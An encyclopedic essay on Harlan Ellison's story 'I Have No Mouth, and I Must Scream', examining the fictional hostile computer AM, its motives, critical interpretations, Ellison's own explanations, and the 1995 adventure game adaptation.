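# Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" and the Hostile Supercomputer AM

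## The story and AM's reasons for hating humanity

"I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" is a science fiction horror story by the American writer Harlan Ellison (1934–2018). A military computer called AM becomes conscious, kills nearly everyone on Earth and keeps five people alive inside itself to torture them. Although the story fills only thirteen magazine pages, AM has become one of the best-known hostile computers in fiction.

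Ellison came from Cleveland, served in the US Army and edited *Rogue* magazine in Chicago. By 1962 he had settled in Los Angeles, where, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Ellison, Harlan*, he began to build a maverick reputation within the genre. He won a Hugo, the World Science Fiction Convention's award, in 1966. Frederik Pohl, editor of the monthly magazine *IF*, then gathered as many of that year's winners as he could into the March 1967 issue, which included Ellison's new story, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", between stories by Isaac Asimov and Roger Zelazny. The story won a Hugo at the 1968 convention in Oakland. The Hugo Awards' *1968 Hugo Awards* lists two other finalists for best short story, by Larry Niven and Samuel R. Delany, both from *Dangerous Visions*, an anthology Ellison had edited.

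Ellison later revised the story, and a computer game followed in 1995, so many summaries now combine details from different versions of AM. The magazine version is vaguer than these summaries, particularly about AM's origins.

### How AM came to exist

Gorrister, one of the five survivors, recounts AM's origin in two short speeches meant to calm Benny, another survivor, whom AM has just blinded. Ted, the narrator, remarks that they have been through this a thousand times. Nobody in the cavern can check Gorrister's account.

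In the story, the Cold War turned into World War Three, which grew so big and complex that people needed computers to handle it. They sank shafts and built a Chinese AM, a Russian AM and a "Yankee" AM. All was well until the builders had added so many elements that they honeycombed the whole planet. Then one day AM woke up, knew who it was and linked itself together. It began "feeding all the killing data" until only five people were left, and it brought them down into its tunnels.

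Gorrister does not explain what the killing data did. Most readers assume it launched nuclear missiles, which is consistent with Ted's mention of the "blasted skin" of the surface.

The story doesn't say which computer woke first. In some summaries, the American machine wakes first and absorbs the other two. In *Manacle-Forged Minds*, John B. Ower takes all three networks to have become conscious before they merged. Both versions are guesses, since Gorrister says only that "one day AM woke up" and doesn't mention a country. The passage quoted from the later text in LitCharts' *God, Humans, and Free Will* confirms that Ellison kept this wording when he revised the story.

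In Gorrister's telling, AM wakes first, and linking the computers is the first thing it does. Gale's study guide *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* reverses this order. There, the computers join up and consciousness arises from the combination, which is a familiar idea about networks.

AM stood at first for Allied Mastercomputer, then for Adaptive Manipulator. After it developed sentience and linked itself up, people called it an Aggressive Menace. Finally the machine called itself AM, no longer as an acronym but as the verb in "I am". Gorrister explains this with *cogito ergo sum*, "I think, therefore I am", the philosopher René Descartes's argument that a thinking being cannot doubt its own existence. Ower hears a second pun, on the passage in Exodus where God speaks to Moses from a burning bush and gives his name as "I am that I am". AM later appears to the survivors as a burning bush.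 Ower contrasts the God of Exodus, who made himself and needs nothing, with AM, which was made by people and is miserable alone.

### A hundred miles for canned food

When the story opens, the five have spent 109 years inside AM. It has kept them at the age they were when it took them, and it has remade most of them. Benny, once a handsome and brilliant college professor, is now mad and looks like a chimpanzee. Gorrister was a conscientious objector and peace marcher who planned ahead, and AM has made him indifferent. AM makes Nimdok use that name instead of his own because it likes strange sounds. He wanders off alone and comes back white and shaking, and the others never learn why. Ellen, the only woman, sleeps with the four men. Ted, the youngest of the five, alternates between tenderness and contempt when he talks about her.

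The story opens with what appears to be Gorrister's corpse, hanging by one foot with its throat cut. It is a trick by AM, and the real Gorrister walks up and looks at it.

The survivors have not eaten for three days, and their last meal was worms. Nimdok has hallucinated canned goods in ice caverns about a hundred miles away. Ted suspects another of AM's tricks, but Ellen wants to go, and they set out on a Thursday, which they know because AM always tells them the date. On the second day AM sends them manna that tastes of boiled boar urine. On the third they cross a valley of rusting computer banks, parts of itself that AM has scrapped. Benny tries to climb towards light filtering down into the valley. AM destroys his eyes by making light pour out of them. That night something huge and stinking comes at the group out of the dark, and Ted runs in terror.

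A hurricane then throws all five along miles of corridor. While Ted is unconscious, AM enters his mind. Afterwards they find the source of the wind, a giant bird asleep beneath the North Pole. AM tells them they may kill the bird if they want to eat, and gives them two bows with arrows and a water pistol. As they walk on, an earthquake swallows Ellen and Nimdok, and a choir of archangels returns their mangled bodies. The two soon get up and walk again, but AM leaves Ellen with a limp and makes the whole group hungrier.

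At last they reach the caverns, and the cans are real, but AM has given the group no way to open them. In a rage, Benny attacks Gorrister and starts to eat his face. Gorrister's scream brings stalactites down from the roof, and they stick upright in the snow. Ted pulls one out and drives it through Benny, then kills Gorrister with another. Ellen understands what Ted is doing and kills Nimdok, and Ted then kills her.

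Ted is still there after what he judges to be some hundreds of years. AM has slowed his sense of time so much that saying the word "now" took him ten months. It has also turned his body into a soft, legless mass of jelly with no mouth. The last line of his narration is the story's title.

### AM's motive

For most of the story, the survivors don't know why AM torments them. Right after Gorrister's speeches, Ted admits that none of them knows why it saved anyone, why it chose these five (which is never explained), or why it made them nearly immortal. AM gives an explanation of sorts for the torment when it enters Ted's mind and leaves him a message in neon letters on a stainless steel pillar.

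In the famous hate speech, AM, which was built to calculate, expresses its loathing as a quantity. It tells Ted that it has 387.44 million miles of printed circuits, roughly four times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. If the word "hate" were engraved on every nanoangstrom of them, AM says, the total would not equal a billionth of the hate it feels for humans at that instant. A nanoangstrom is about ten thousand times smaller than a proton, so the engravings would be physically impossible, and there would be about 6 × 10³⁰ of them.

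But AM gives no reason for its hatred in the speech. It says only how much it hates humanity and when the hatred began ("since I began to live"). Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction* quotes the whole message, and a reader who saw it only there would not learn why AM hates people.

Ted, the narrator, explains why AM hates humanity. People built AM to run a war and accidentally made it sentient. It could think but could do nothing with its thoughts: "He could not wander, he could not wonder, he could not belong." In a frenzy over this, AM killed everyone but five people. The killing didn't help, because AM was still a machine in the ground and now had no war to run, so it kept the five for revenge. Ted says revenge would never use up AM's hatred and would only keep it "reminded, amused, proficient at hating man", but tormenting the five was all AM had to do for eternity.

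AM is imprisoned in an odd sense, since it makes weather, rebuilds bodies and occupies most of the planet. But it has nothing to want beyond the purpose its builders gave it, and no one to be with. Ower describes AM in Descartes's terms, as a pure intellect that can perceive and manipulate the world but never join it. He also argues that AM's contempt for its captives is envy of their bodies, their sexual lives and ultimately their ability to die. AM's giggling whenever Ellen has sex with one of the men fits this reading, but the interpretation is Ower's, and neither AM nor Ted offers it in the story.

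Ted also gives a second explanation, that all machines have always felt an "innate loathing" for the soft creatures who build them. If this were true, AM would have hated people even without being imprisoned. Darren Harris-Fain, in *Created in the Image of God* (1991), finds it hard to imagine a toaster bearing malice towards its maker, and suspects that the line mostly expresses Ted's own hatred of humanity. He is probably right. AM's imprisonment is a much better explanation, since it accounts for both the slaughter and AM's decision to keep five people alive.

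In the version many readers know, people created AM to think, but there was nothing it could do with "that creativity", and the Gale guide accordingly presents the story as one about thwarted creativity. Harris-Fain compared the printings and found that the magazine version and the two collections that followed, in 1967 and 1971, have people allowing AM "to think, but to do nothing with it". The word "creativity" first appears in *The Fantasies of Harlan Ellison* in 1979. AM can therefore be read as a frustrated artist in the revised story, but in the 1967 version it is more simply a mind with nothing to do.

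### What AM cannot do

AM can keep a person alive through months of starvation and repair a crushed body, as it does with Ellen and Nimdok after the earthquake, but it cannot bring back the dead. Ted sees this just after the first three killings, when AM draws in its breath and does nothing, and he concludes that AM is not God.

LitCharts goes further and holds that AM cannot create life at all. The magazine text is less clear. AM has made a bird with a head the size of a Tudor mansion, and it breathes, shrugs and sleeps. Ted expects it to vanish as soon as AM gets bored, but he doesn't say whether it is alive.

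AM's other weakness is its speed or attention. It had blocked earlier suicide attempts, and Ted is sure it would block this one too if it had time. After Nimdok's death, he reckons he has a heartbeat left before AM intervenes. AM could have stopped the survivors from killing each other but failed to, and its own habits gave Ted the opening. He knew that AM would let Benny go on chewing, since Gorrister would suffer and not die. The weapons came from a scream that AM's joke with the cans had provoked. Even the idea came from AM in a way, because Ted saw that the five were "immortal, yes, but not indestructible" when AM withdrew from his mind.

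The ending depends on both of AM's weaknesses. If AM could raise the dead, Ted's killings would have given his friends only a few minutes' rest. If AM had reacted faster, Ted would have managed one killing at most. AM learns from the episode and gives Ted a new body that cannot run into a wall, hold its breath or cut its own throat. Ted takes some comfort in the other four being safe, but concedes that AM has won.

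### Ted as a witness

Everything above comes from Ted, and there is good reason to doubt him.

Shortly before the hurricane, Ted, the narrator, says the others hate him because AM has affected him least. He calls them scum who have lined up against him, and insists that he is "the only one still sane and whole" and that AM has not tampered with his mind. Then the fit passes and he starts to cry. A few pages later he directly contradicts himself, describing AM walking through his brain and looking over a century of damage, including rerouted synapses and a pit in the middle with things gibbering at the bottom.

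Diane Andrews Henningfeld (2002), in an essay for the Gale guide, compares Ted to Edgar Allan Poe's mad narrators, who also protest their sanity. She starts with Ted's claim that Ellen enjoys her situation, which is hard to believe in that place. If he is wrong about her, he may be wrong about the others. Admiring the killings as a sacrifice depends on Ted thinking clearly when he commits them. Ted seems aware of this problem. He could not read Ellen's face as she died, and says only that her expression might have been a thank-you before adding, "Please."

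Henningfeld takes doubt about Ted's account so far that it becomes uncertain whether there were ever five survivors. Nothing in the story rules this out, since Ted has no mouth and presumably no listener. But that doubt applies equally to every event, so it doesn't help much in understanding AM. A narrower doubt is more useful, because Ted is more reliable about what AM does to people than about what it thinks. AM's conduct and the words Ted directly attributes to it are evidence that it hates humans, but the claim that it hates them *because* they trapped it depends on a page of explanation from a paranoid man, composed after AM had been inside his mind. AM may have put the explanation there, or Ted may have worked it out himself, and he had his own reasons for imagining a powerless, trapped mind full of hatred.

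### Pohl's cuts, and the talkfields

Pohl edited the story before *IF* published it in 1967 because he thought some passages might offend the mothers of the magazine's younger readers. According to Harris-Fain, he removed a reference to masturbation and every mention of Benny's former homosexuality and of the enormous penis AM had given him, and he softened Ted's abuse of Ellen. Later editions restored this material.

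Two of the cuts concern AM. In one, Ted describes the way AM dreams up new tortures as masturbation, which makes them a pleasure for AM as well as a punishment for its victims. (The line was in print by 1970, in the anthology Ower quotes it from.) The other is a reference to Benny's homosexuality, which AM has taken from him along with his looks and his mind. The fuller text therefore shows a machine that studies its victims quite closely.

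The magazine also lacked the talkfields, the strips of punched-tape code that represent AM's own speech in later editions. They use an old teleprinter alphabet that most readers can't decipher. According to the Gale guide's summary of her essay, Joann P. Cobb observed that readers therefore depend on Ted to translate. Printers also had trouble with the strips, and according to Harris-Fain only *The Essential Ellison* (1987) positioned them correctly. One strip reads "I think, therefore I AM" when decoded, and the other gives the same statement in Latin. These are the only words of AM's that readers get directly rather than through Ted, and they do not mention hatred.

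## What Ellison said about the story, and what critics answered

Ellison kept explaining the story for more than forty years, and his explanations aren't always consistent with each other or with the text. Critics began publishing their own interpretations in the 1970s.

### One night, or a year and a half

Ellison took the title from the caption of a cartoon by his friend William Rotsler, which showed a rag doll with no mouth. His next inspiration was a drawing by the California artist Dennis Smith of a black humanoid figure that also had no mouth. Smith's pictures had prompted earlier Ellison stories, and *IF* printed his art with this one. Rotsler's doll and Smith's figure both resemble what Ted becomes on the last page. Ellison may well have started from that image and then invented AM as something that could do this to a person.

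Ellison gave two accounts of how long the story took to write. The better-known one is that he wrote it in one night and one draft. Toperzer (2013), in *Interview with Harlan Ellison*, reminded him that he had told earlier interviewers this, and Ellison didn't object. Chrononauts' *Episode 46.5 transcription* (2025), from a podcast on the history of science fiction, repeats the single night as fact. But according to The Bedlam Files' *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, Ellison wrote in his original introduction that the story took him a year and a half, working in various hotel rooms.

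The one-night version sounds like other things Ellison said about himself. In *No! Repent! From! Harlan!*, Wiater says Ellison wrote "'Repent, Harlequin!' Said the Ticktockman", his earlier Hugo winner, in six hours in the attic room of a Pennsylvania inn and published it almost unchanged. "I don't rewrite," Ellison says in The A.V. Club's 2008 interview *Harlan Ellison, Part Two*. But he certainly rewrote this story. Harris-Fain found that the passage of time matters to "it" in the magazine and to "him ... it ... AM" in the 1979 text, so that Ted can no longer settle on a pronoun. Both accounts of the writing would be true if Ellison carried a fragment from hotel to hotel and finished it in one night, but that is a guess. The introduction is the better evidence, because he wrote it much closer to the event.

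### The universe, the knife and the unloved child

Ellison's fullest explanation of AM comes from the 2013 interview. He was 79, and Toperzer was calling for Night Dive Studios, which had reissued the computer game, so some of what he said about the characters fits the game better than the story. (He calls Benny a brute, for instance, when the story's Benny had been a professor.)

Toperzer asked Ellison how he envisioned God. Ellison, who called himself a "stiff-necked Jewish atheist", a phrase he took from the jazz critic Nat Hentoff, answered that AM is a godlike figure with no mercy. He said he had given AM the character of the universe as he saw it, which runs on principles people don't understand and is indifferent to people, so that you can win the lottery one day and get colon cancer another.

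In the same answer, Ellison said that AM, like almost anything people invent, has its makers' flaws. He gave the example of a knife. You can use it to cut your meat or whittle a flute for a child, but a thug can use it to kill you for your food stamps. He described AM as frustrated because it has sentience and great powers but can't go anywhere or do anything, like "the unloved child of a family that doesn't pay it any attention". Later he compared AM to the angry God of Jonathan Edwards, the eighteenth-century American preacher. He said that when he voiced AM, he played it as a "malign thug", a phrase he credited to Mark Twain.

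These ideas are hard to reconcile. A universe that doesn't care has no reason to keep five people alive for 109 years. Ellison said that AM acts at random, but very little in the story supports this. Lottery wins and cancers happen to people by chance, whereas AM deliberately starves its captives and chooses torments to suit them.

Twain's remark, as Harris-Fain quotes it, is that anyone who believes in an all-powerful deity and looks at the state of the universe has to conclude that God is a malign thug. Ellison didn't believe in such a deity. He thought nobody was responsible for the world's misery, but that anyone who did run the world with these results would be a sadist, as AM is. On this reading, Ellison took the suffering from an uncaring universe and added a mind that intends it, and that mind is the source of the hatred.

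The knife comparison is harder to defend. A knife has no grievance, and whether it carves or kills depends on who is holding it. That describes the three war computers before AM woke up, but afterwards nobody controlled AM. The comparison to an unloved child explains the grievance very well and is close to Ted's own explanation in the story, but it gives a different cause for the hatred. If AM hates because its makers were hateful, gentler people could have built the same imprisoned machine and survived, but if it hates because it is trapped, they would have died too. Ellison seems to have believed both explanations, and both can be true, since violent parents who ignore a child may pass on their temper and also give the child reason to use it. He doesn't say how much of AM's hatred he attributed to each.

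### Misuse, typewriters and forecasts

The knife relates to another of Ellison's claims, that the story is a warning about the misuse of technology. The Bedlam Files quotes him saying that it "is not anti-technology" and that he opposed "misuse by humans", but gives no source. People usually trace the remark about misuse to an interview on Webderland, the Ellison website that Rick Wyatt used to run. The site's index, *Harlan's Words*, lists that interview as one about the Internet, in which Ellison also discusses why computers may be "the Enemy of Art". If the remark does come from there, Ellison made it in a conversation about the Internet and writing, and it is hardly a considered reading of the story.

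He put the idea more fully when discussing his screenplay of Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*. "The only thing that can make machines hurt us is ourselves," Harris-Fain quotes him as saying. Ellison also said that if mad people program machines, the machines will be mad. His 1960 novel *The Sound of a Scythe* has a supercomputer much like AM that stays benevolent because it obeys Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that stop a robot from harming people. So Ellison didn't consider thinking machines hostile by nature, even though Ted speaks of the "innate loathing" of machines.

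His dislike of writing on computers is a separate matter. His collection *Slippage* opens with a declaration, in capitals, that he has no computer or modem and is not a Luddite. He told Wiater that he owned a photocopier, a fax machine and a modern car, and that people should use whatever level of technology does the job best. For his own work he thought that was a manual typewriter, because art ought to be difficult. He complained about Internet piracy in Writer's Digest's *Not Brave, But Fearless* (2004), and about Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia in Amazing Stories' *Interview with SFWA Grand Master Harlan Ellison* (2014).

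Ellison makes no forecast about real artificial intelligence in any of these interviews. The closest he comes is the remark about *I, Robot*, which concerns what programmers might do, and he gives no date or likelihood. He told Toperzer that humanity would probably be gone in another two hundred years, but he was comparing people with ants and didn't mention machines. The Bedlam Files calls the story "disturbingly prescient", which is a later reader's judgement.

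### AM as God

"AM is God," Ellison said in 2013. Critics had made similar claims for decades. In 1974, Ower read the five captives as a parody of the Chosen People, picked out for endless bondage with no promised land. He contrasted the story with a Christian "circle of love", in which God makes people out of love and they complete the circle by loving him back. In the story, people build AM for war, and it turns that violence on them.

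Charles J. Brady's "The Computer as a Symbol of God" (1976) argued, as Harris-Fain reports it, that Ellison was attacking "God-the-puppet-master", who pulls all the strings from behind the scenes. Brady considered this figure an idol, not the real God, and so concluded that the story is neither atheistic nor blasphemous. Harris-Fain thought Ellison meant it to be blasphemous, and pointed to Ellison's statement elsewhere: "There is no God.... We are God." Harris-Fain's reading is more convincing, because Brady's defence depends on contrasting the idol with a true God, and the story contains only AM.

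Ellison also strengthened the religious language over time. The 1967 text already had the manna and the burning bush, but Ted's phrase "God as Daddy the Deranged" first appears in the 1979 text, after Ower and Brady had published. Ellison did not necessarily take the idea from them, since he had already written a mad god into "The Deathbird" in 1973. Still, the phrase is poor evidence of what he had in mind in 1967. Ted also says in the 1979 text that "AM wasn't God, he was a machine", so Ellison later contradicted his own narrator.

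In a foreword to the story for a 1970 anthology, Willis E. McNelly suggested a simpler reading of the biblical references, in which AM knows all the ancient myths and uses its knowledge to pervert them. AM stages the burning bush and the heavenly choir as part of the torture. If McNelly is right, readers can learn more from these scenes about AM's cruelty than about Ellison's theology.

Jeremy Withers argued in "Medieval and Futuristic Hells" (2017) that Dante also influenced the story, and The Bedlam Files calls the ice cavern its Ninth Circle. In that circle of Dante's *Inferno*, traitors lie frozen in ice, and Count Ugolino gnaws the head of the archbishop who starved him to death. Benny, starving in an ice cavern, chews Gorrister's face, and the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence. But Dante's sinners get punishments that match their sins, and AM does nearly the reverse. It ruined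 what was best in Benny, a professor, and Gorrister, a peace marcher, by damaging Benny's intelligence and Gorrister's conscience.

### Ted's double

Other critics interpreted AM psychologically. Ower gave a Freudian reading of AM as an infantile mind that enjoys making people eat filth and whose loathing of Ted is really self-loathing. He took AM's habit of scrapping parts of its own circuitry as a frustrated wish to die, though Ted gives a more ordinary reason, that AM strives for perfection. Ower's better observation is that the story's title describes AM as well as Ted. Harris-Fain agreed, arguing that AM can communicate only through violence and talkfields that nobody can read.

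Harris-Fain thought Ted and AM resemble each other in many ways. AM feeds and heals its captives as well as hurting them. Ted curses Ellen throughout, yet he and Benny walk ahead of and behind her so that any danger will reach one of them first. Harris-Fain suspected Ted of projecting, but he wouldn't go as far as George Edgar Slusser, who in 1977 called Ted "the true creator of this hate machine". He reasoned that AM's hatred is real unless the whole story happens in Ted's head.

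Joseph Francavilla read AM as the dark half of human nature and Ted as the half that belongs to Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods for humanity. In a 1994 essay on the divided self, he paired the story with Ellison's "Shatterday", in which a man phones his own apartment and hears himself answer. Francavilla's reading is quite close to Ellison's own statement that AM represents "the dichotomous nature of the human race", but much further from the random universe Ellison described in 2013.

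Some readers have also seen Ellison himself in AM. The Bedlam Files compares the hate speech to a 1982 newspaper column in which Ellison imagined carving an obscenity a million billion times on fragments of the sand in the Gobi desert and still failing to express how bad his day had been. The two are obviously alike, but the column came fifteen years after the story, so Ellison could have been parodying his own most famous passage.

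### The killings as kindness

Ellison consistently described the ending in positive terms. In 2013 he called the killings "an act of great mercy" and said they reveal a spark of humanity that "will do the unspeakable in the name of kindness". In his 1981 memoir of the story, published in the collection *Fantastic Lives*, he described Ted as aspiring to godhood through heroism. The editors of *The Essential Ellison* reported that he intended "a positive, humanistic, upbeat story".

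Slusser was less sure, and thought Ted might be acting from "misguided love or disguised hate". Francavilla saw no redemption either, only two irreconcilable forces permanently locked together. The Gale guide adds that Ted destroys his last human company by killing the others, which leaves him in AM's position, conscious and alone. None of this rules out mercy, since Ted could have done the others a kindness and still have turned himself into something like AM.

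Ellison raises a more awkward objection. He told Toperzer that Ted is psychotic, that anything Ted says may be a delusion, and that the reader has nobody to rely on. If so, it is risky to accept Ted's account of his own kindness. The best support for that account is that Ellen joined in the killing, which would mean that a second person judged death to be better than AM. But the reader has only Ted's word that she did, and how strongly her act supports his account depends on what sort of person she is.

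### The dispute over Ellen

Ower called Ellen "a vicious trollop" and found her sentimentality repugnant, repeating Ted's opinion as though it were a fact about her. The Gale guide is more careful. It points out that Ted calls her both a slut and "pristine-pure", casting her as either Eve the temptress or the Virgin Mary, so she never becomes an individual.

Ellison answered that Ellen is the only really decent person of the five, and she cares about the others and tries to ease their pain. Her behaviour mostly supports this. Chrononauts recounts that when Benny tries to climb out of the valley, she begs the men to help him, and they slap and kick her for it. Ower seems to have missed this or given it less weight than Ted's insults.

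Ellison also insisted that she is black, and that he had said so very clearly. But he quoted the line differently in 2008 and 2013. The first version was "her face, black against the snow", which could just mean a dark shape on a white background. The second was "Her black face against the snow", which describes the face itself as black. Many readers have missed this detail. Two of the Chrononauts hosts, who admired the story, agreed that Ellison barely describes the characters physically, and one had assumed from the names that the characters were western Europeans.

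Her race doesn't answer the complaint about how Ellison wrote her. If anything it makes it worse, because the story then has four men taking turns having sex with a black woman and hitting her when she objects to their cruelty. The contempt in the narration can fairly be attributed to Ted, whose mind AM has damaged, but Ellison chose to make her the only woman among the five and to make sex most of her part.

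### How far Ellison's word goes

Ellen's colour is also the point of an anecdote Ellison told The A.V. Club in 2008. Years before, he had sat at the back of a session of the Modern Language Association, the American association of literature scholars, while a Jesuit priest gave a paper on the story. The priest talked about Apollo and Dionysus, God against man, and Ellen as a "bitch-goddess". Ellison thought the paper was smart but "absolutely all wrong". When the moderator invited him up, Ellison told the priest he had failed to notice that Ellen was black, and read the relevant line aloud. He concluded that academics find what they wish to find in a story.

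Ellison's argument proves less than he thought. It does damage the part of the paper about Ellen, since anyone who builds a theory on her ought to notice what she looks like. But by his own account he said nothing against the part about God and man, and by 2013 he was himself calling AM God.

Elsewhere in the same interview he was more modest. He recalled a woman who had phoned to say that his story "Paingod" had stopped her from killing herself. He was proud for a while, then thought that if he took credit for saving her, he would also have to take the blame if a reader shot people from a tower. He decided that he couldn't be responsible for what readers did with his work. In 2014 he went further, quoting the novelist Irwin Shaw to Amazing Stories as saying that a writer's explanations of a book are "often not the real reasons" for it.

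Shaw's warning suits the 2013 interview, in which Ellison, by then an old man, explained a story he had written in his early thirties and had revised and adapted since. It applies less to matters of fact, on which few sources are better than Ellison. Two of Ellison's own books print a line in which Ellen has "five men all to herself", although there are only four. Harris-Fain was preparing to argue that AM was the fifth man, and that this showed how human and how sexual the machine had become. He dropped the argument after he checked the later editions, asked Ellison, and learned that "five" was a mistake.

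## AM in games, film and web series

Fans credit AM with inspiring many later works, but the evidence varies a lot. A few makers have named Ellison's story as a source. In one famous case, a film's credits acknowledge a debt to Ellison that its director denied. For most of the others, the only evidence is that their computers resemble AM. The 1995 computer game is the one certain case, since Ellison co-designed it and voiced AM.

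### Ellison, Sears and Mullich

Ellison was an unlikely game designer. In 1987 he had called computer entertainment "an oxymoron", according to Jimmy Maher's 2021 history of the game, also titled *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*. In 1992 Pat Ketchum, co-founder of a small Californian publisher called Cyberdreams, asked him for the rights, and Ellison agreed to work on the game as well. His accounts of why he agreed differ. Around the time of the release he wrote that Cyberdreams had goaded him by suggesting he might not be capable of it. In 2013 he told Toperzer that the company had offered him "quite a lot of money", but later in the same conversation he said he couldn't clearly recall his reasons.

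Cyberdreams paired Ellison with David Sears, a magazine journalist who had never made a game. Sears had hoped for one of Ellison's other stories. The characters in "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" have almost no past, and the narrator ends up as a lump of jelly. Sears told Cork (2025), in *What Is I Have No Mouth, And I Must Scream?*, that game developers were saying nobody could turn it into a game. He found a way to adapt the story by asking Ellison why AM had saved these five people in particular, a question Ellison said nobody had ever asked him.

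The story has no answer, so they made one up. Each of the five had suffered or done something terrible before the war, and this made them especially rewarding to torment. (Ellison seems to have half forgotten this. In 2013, in an interview about the game, he said he had never explained AM's choice.)

Ellison and Sears worked side by side at Ellison's house, Sears on a computer and Ellison on a manual typewriter. Sears then spent six weeks at home in Mississippi finishing the design. In 1993 Ellison gave the keynote speech at the game developers' annual conference, where he set out a fishbowl and told the audience to fill it with business cards for Sears, who needed a job. Three days later Sears had a job at another company, and work on the game stopped for at least six months.

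David Mullich, a new producer at Cyberdreams, took over the game. He had once made a game from *The Prisoner*, a British television series about a captive spy, and "I Have No Mouth" was his favourite short story. According to the games site Kotaku, he inherited a half-finished design. He couldn't consult Sears, and Ellison's memory of their discussions was hazy, so Mullich worked out the puzzles himself and expanded a few lines of dialogue per encounter into full conversations. When Ellison first saw a page of this dialogue, he asked who had written "this shit". Mullich admitted that he had and told Ellison to make it better. Ellison sometimes did, going into his office and coming back with new pages.

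Mullich estimates that Ellison wrote about a fifth of the game's dialogue. Mullich told Cork that he and Sears split the rest evenly, but Maher reports that Mullich claimed half of the total for himself and credited Sears with 30 per cent. By either account, Ellison did not write most of the dialogue, so the game is weaker evidence than the story for what he thought about AM.

### Five people with something to face

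In the game, Gorrister was a truck driver who had his wife committed to a mental institution. Ted was a con artist who preyed on women. Nimdok assisted Josef Mengele, the Nazi doctor who experimented on prisoners at Auschwitz. Benny was an army officer who, depending on the account, either abandoned his men or killed some of them. Ellen was a computer engineer whose co-worker raped her. To torture them, AM puts each through a surreal scenario built from their past. The player tries to get them to behave better than they did the first time.

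This scheme doesn't really suit Ellen, who had done nothing wrong. Kotaku lists her rape among the things the five feel guilty about, but in the game she has to confront the rapist and overcome her terror of yellow, the colour he wore. This is an act of courage rather than atonement. Mullich wrote the confrontation at night in a children's cancer ward, where his infant son was having chemotherapy. He based Ellen's fear on that of a teenage patient who woke up terrified of dying.

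Benny changed the most in the game. He was a gay professor in the story, and neither Ellison nor Mullich could clearly explain how he became a soldier with a wife. Sears thought Benny was still gay in his draft, and Mullich later called the change a lost opportunity. Pohl had already cut the same part of Benny's past from the magazine version of the story.

In the game, AM keeps the captives alive and reshapes their bodies using techniques that Nimdok helped develop for the Nazis. The story never explains how AM does either. The game's AM thus gets both its purpose and its methods from people, which fits Ellison's remark that AM has its makers' flaws. Mullich waited for a scandal about Nimdok and says it never came, though Ellison remembered trouble in Germany. Asked whether the game risked trivialising the Holocaust, Ellison said that nothing could trivialise it and that people should mention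 it anywhere, even on bubble-gum wrappers.

### Gorrister's test

Gorrister begins on an iron airship above a desert, with a hole in his chest where his heart was. He wants to die, and AM offers him the chance but then sabotages every means of doing it. Eventually he reaches a roadside diner with a meat locker, where his wife Glynnis and her mother are hanging from hooks. The player solves the scenario by having him take Glynnis down.

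Ellison was delighted with this and told Mullich that no one would think of it. Mullich answered that it was the first thing players would try. Readers have to wait to see what Gorrister does, but adventure game players click on everything they see, and they would free Glynnis without thinking about forgiveness. So Mullich added several steps that players had to complete first. He gave each one a psychological meaning and planted clues to it in the conversations and in a hint system called the Cultural Encyclopedia.

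The makers describe the meaning of the scene differently. Ellison said that Gorrister has to forgive his wife for whatever "marital perfidy" had separated them. In Kotaku's version, Gorrister feels guilty for having her committed and is forgiving himself. Kotaku's version fits the finished game better, because Gorrister is suicidal over what he did and learns that his mother-in-law, who had hounded him about it, blamed herself too.

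A portrait in the corner of the screen shows each character's progress. Its background starts black and lightens through shades of green towards white as the character faces the past. A character who dies goes back to a cage and can try again, but the player can't reach the best ending unless all five have improved.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the game *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* criticises it for offering "no true moral choices", because progress depends on doing whatever the designers consider virtuous. This is a little harsh, since players can behave badly and still reach a worse ending. But the portrait does undermine Ellison's purpose. He hoped players would make an unpleasant choice because it was right, knowing they would not benefit from it. Ted does this in the story, and AM punishes him horribly. In the game, a good deed brightens the portrait and brings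 the best ending closer, so players can see that they benefit from it.

### Whether anyone can win

Ellison at first insisted on keeping the story's ending, and liked the idea of a game nobody could win. Sears had to explain that players wouldn't accept defeat on every path. He argued that the game could give humanity another chance and still be true to Ellison, because there was "every chance these people are going to screw it up again". Ellison gave way, grudgingly by Maher's account, but went on describing the game as unwinnable for the rest of his life. He was more careful in another interview from 2013, saying that the more nobly you played, the closer you came to succeeding, but that you could never beat it.

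The finale takes place inside AM's mind, which looks like a bleeding brain. The player sends in one of the five, who meets AM's id, ego and superego (Sigmund Freud's names for the instincts, the conscious self and the conscience). The Russian and Chinese computers also appear as separate characters with their own plans. In the game, the American machine woke first and absorbed the other two. The story leaves this open, and many summaries of it probably take the detail from the game.

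The game has seven endings. In five of them, AM turns the last character into the "great, soft jelly thing" from the story's final page. In one of these five, the player trusts the Russian and Chinese computers, which take over from AM and let it choose what happens to the last human. In the sixth ending, the player shuts down only part of AM's mind, and the rest cuts off life support to 750 people who have been frozen on the Moon since before the war. In the best ending, all three computers are destroyed, the 750 wake up, and the Earth will be habitable again in 300 years.

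Even then, according to the encyclopedia's entry, four of the five captives die, and the last stays behind forever to guard the empty hardware. Ellison's claim is therefore true of the people the player has been looking after, but not of humanity. This is a significant change from the story, in which Ted kills his friends to end their pain and there is nobody else left to save. In the game, the captives give up their lives for a future population.

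Cyberdreams released the game in late 1995. *Computer Gaming World*, which had mocked Ellison's conference speech, named it adventure game of the year. Mullich thinks it sold only about 40,000 copies. Ellison sued for unpaid royalties in 1996, and Cyberdreams went out of business the following year.

### AM's voice

Mullich's first idea for the voice of AM was John de Lancie, who played the mischievous godlike being Q in *Star Trek*. Ellison didn't want anyone from the show, which he had been quarrelling with since the 1960s over changes to a script. Mullich knew Ellison had recorded the story as an audiobook, so he suggested Ellison voice AM himself.

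In the story, Ted only reads AM's hate speech, but in the game Ellison speaks it at the start, with obvious rage and a good deal of enjoyment. Most people's idea of a murderous computer's voice came from HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which kills almost an entire spaceship crew without raising its voice. Ellison made his remark about the malign thug when Toperzer raised this contrast. HAL's calm makes sense because it still has a mission and regards the crew as a danger to it, whereas AM's war ended a century ago and left it no reason to be calm. Kotaku also describes the performance as bored and grumpy, which suits a machine that has been repeating itself for 109 years.

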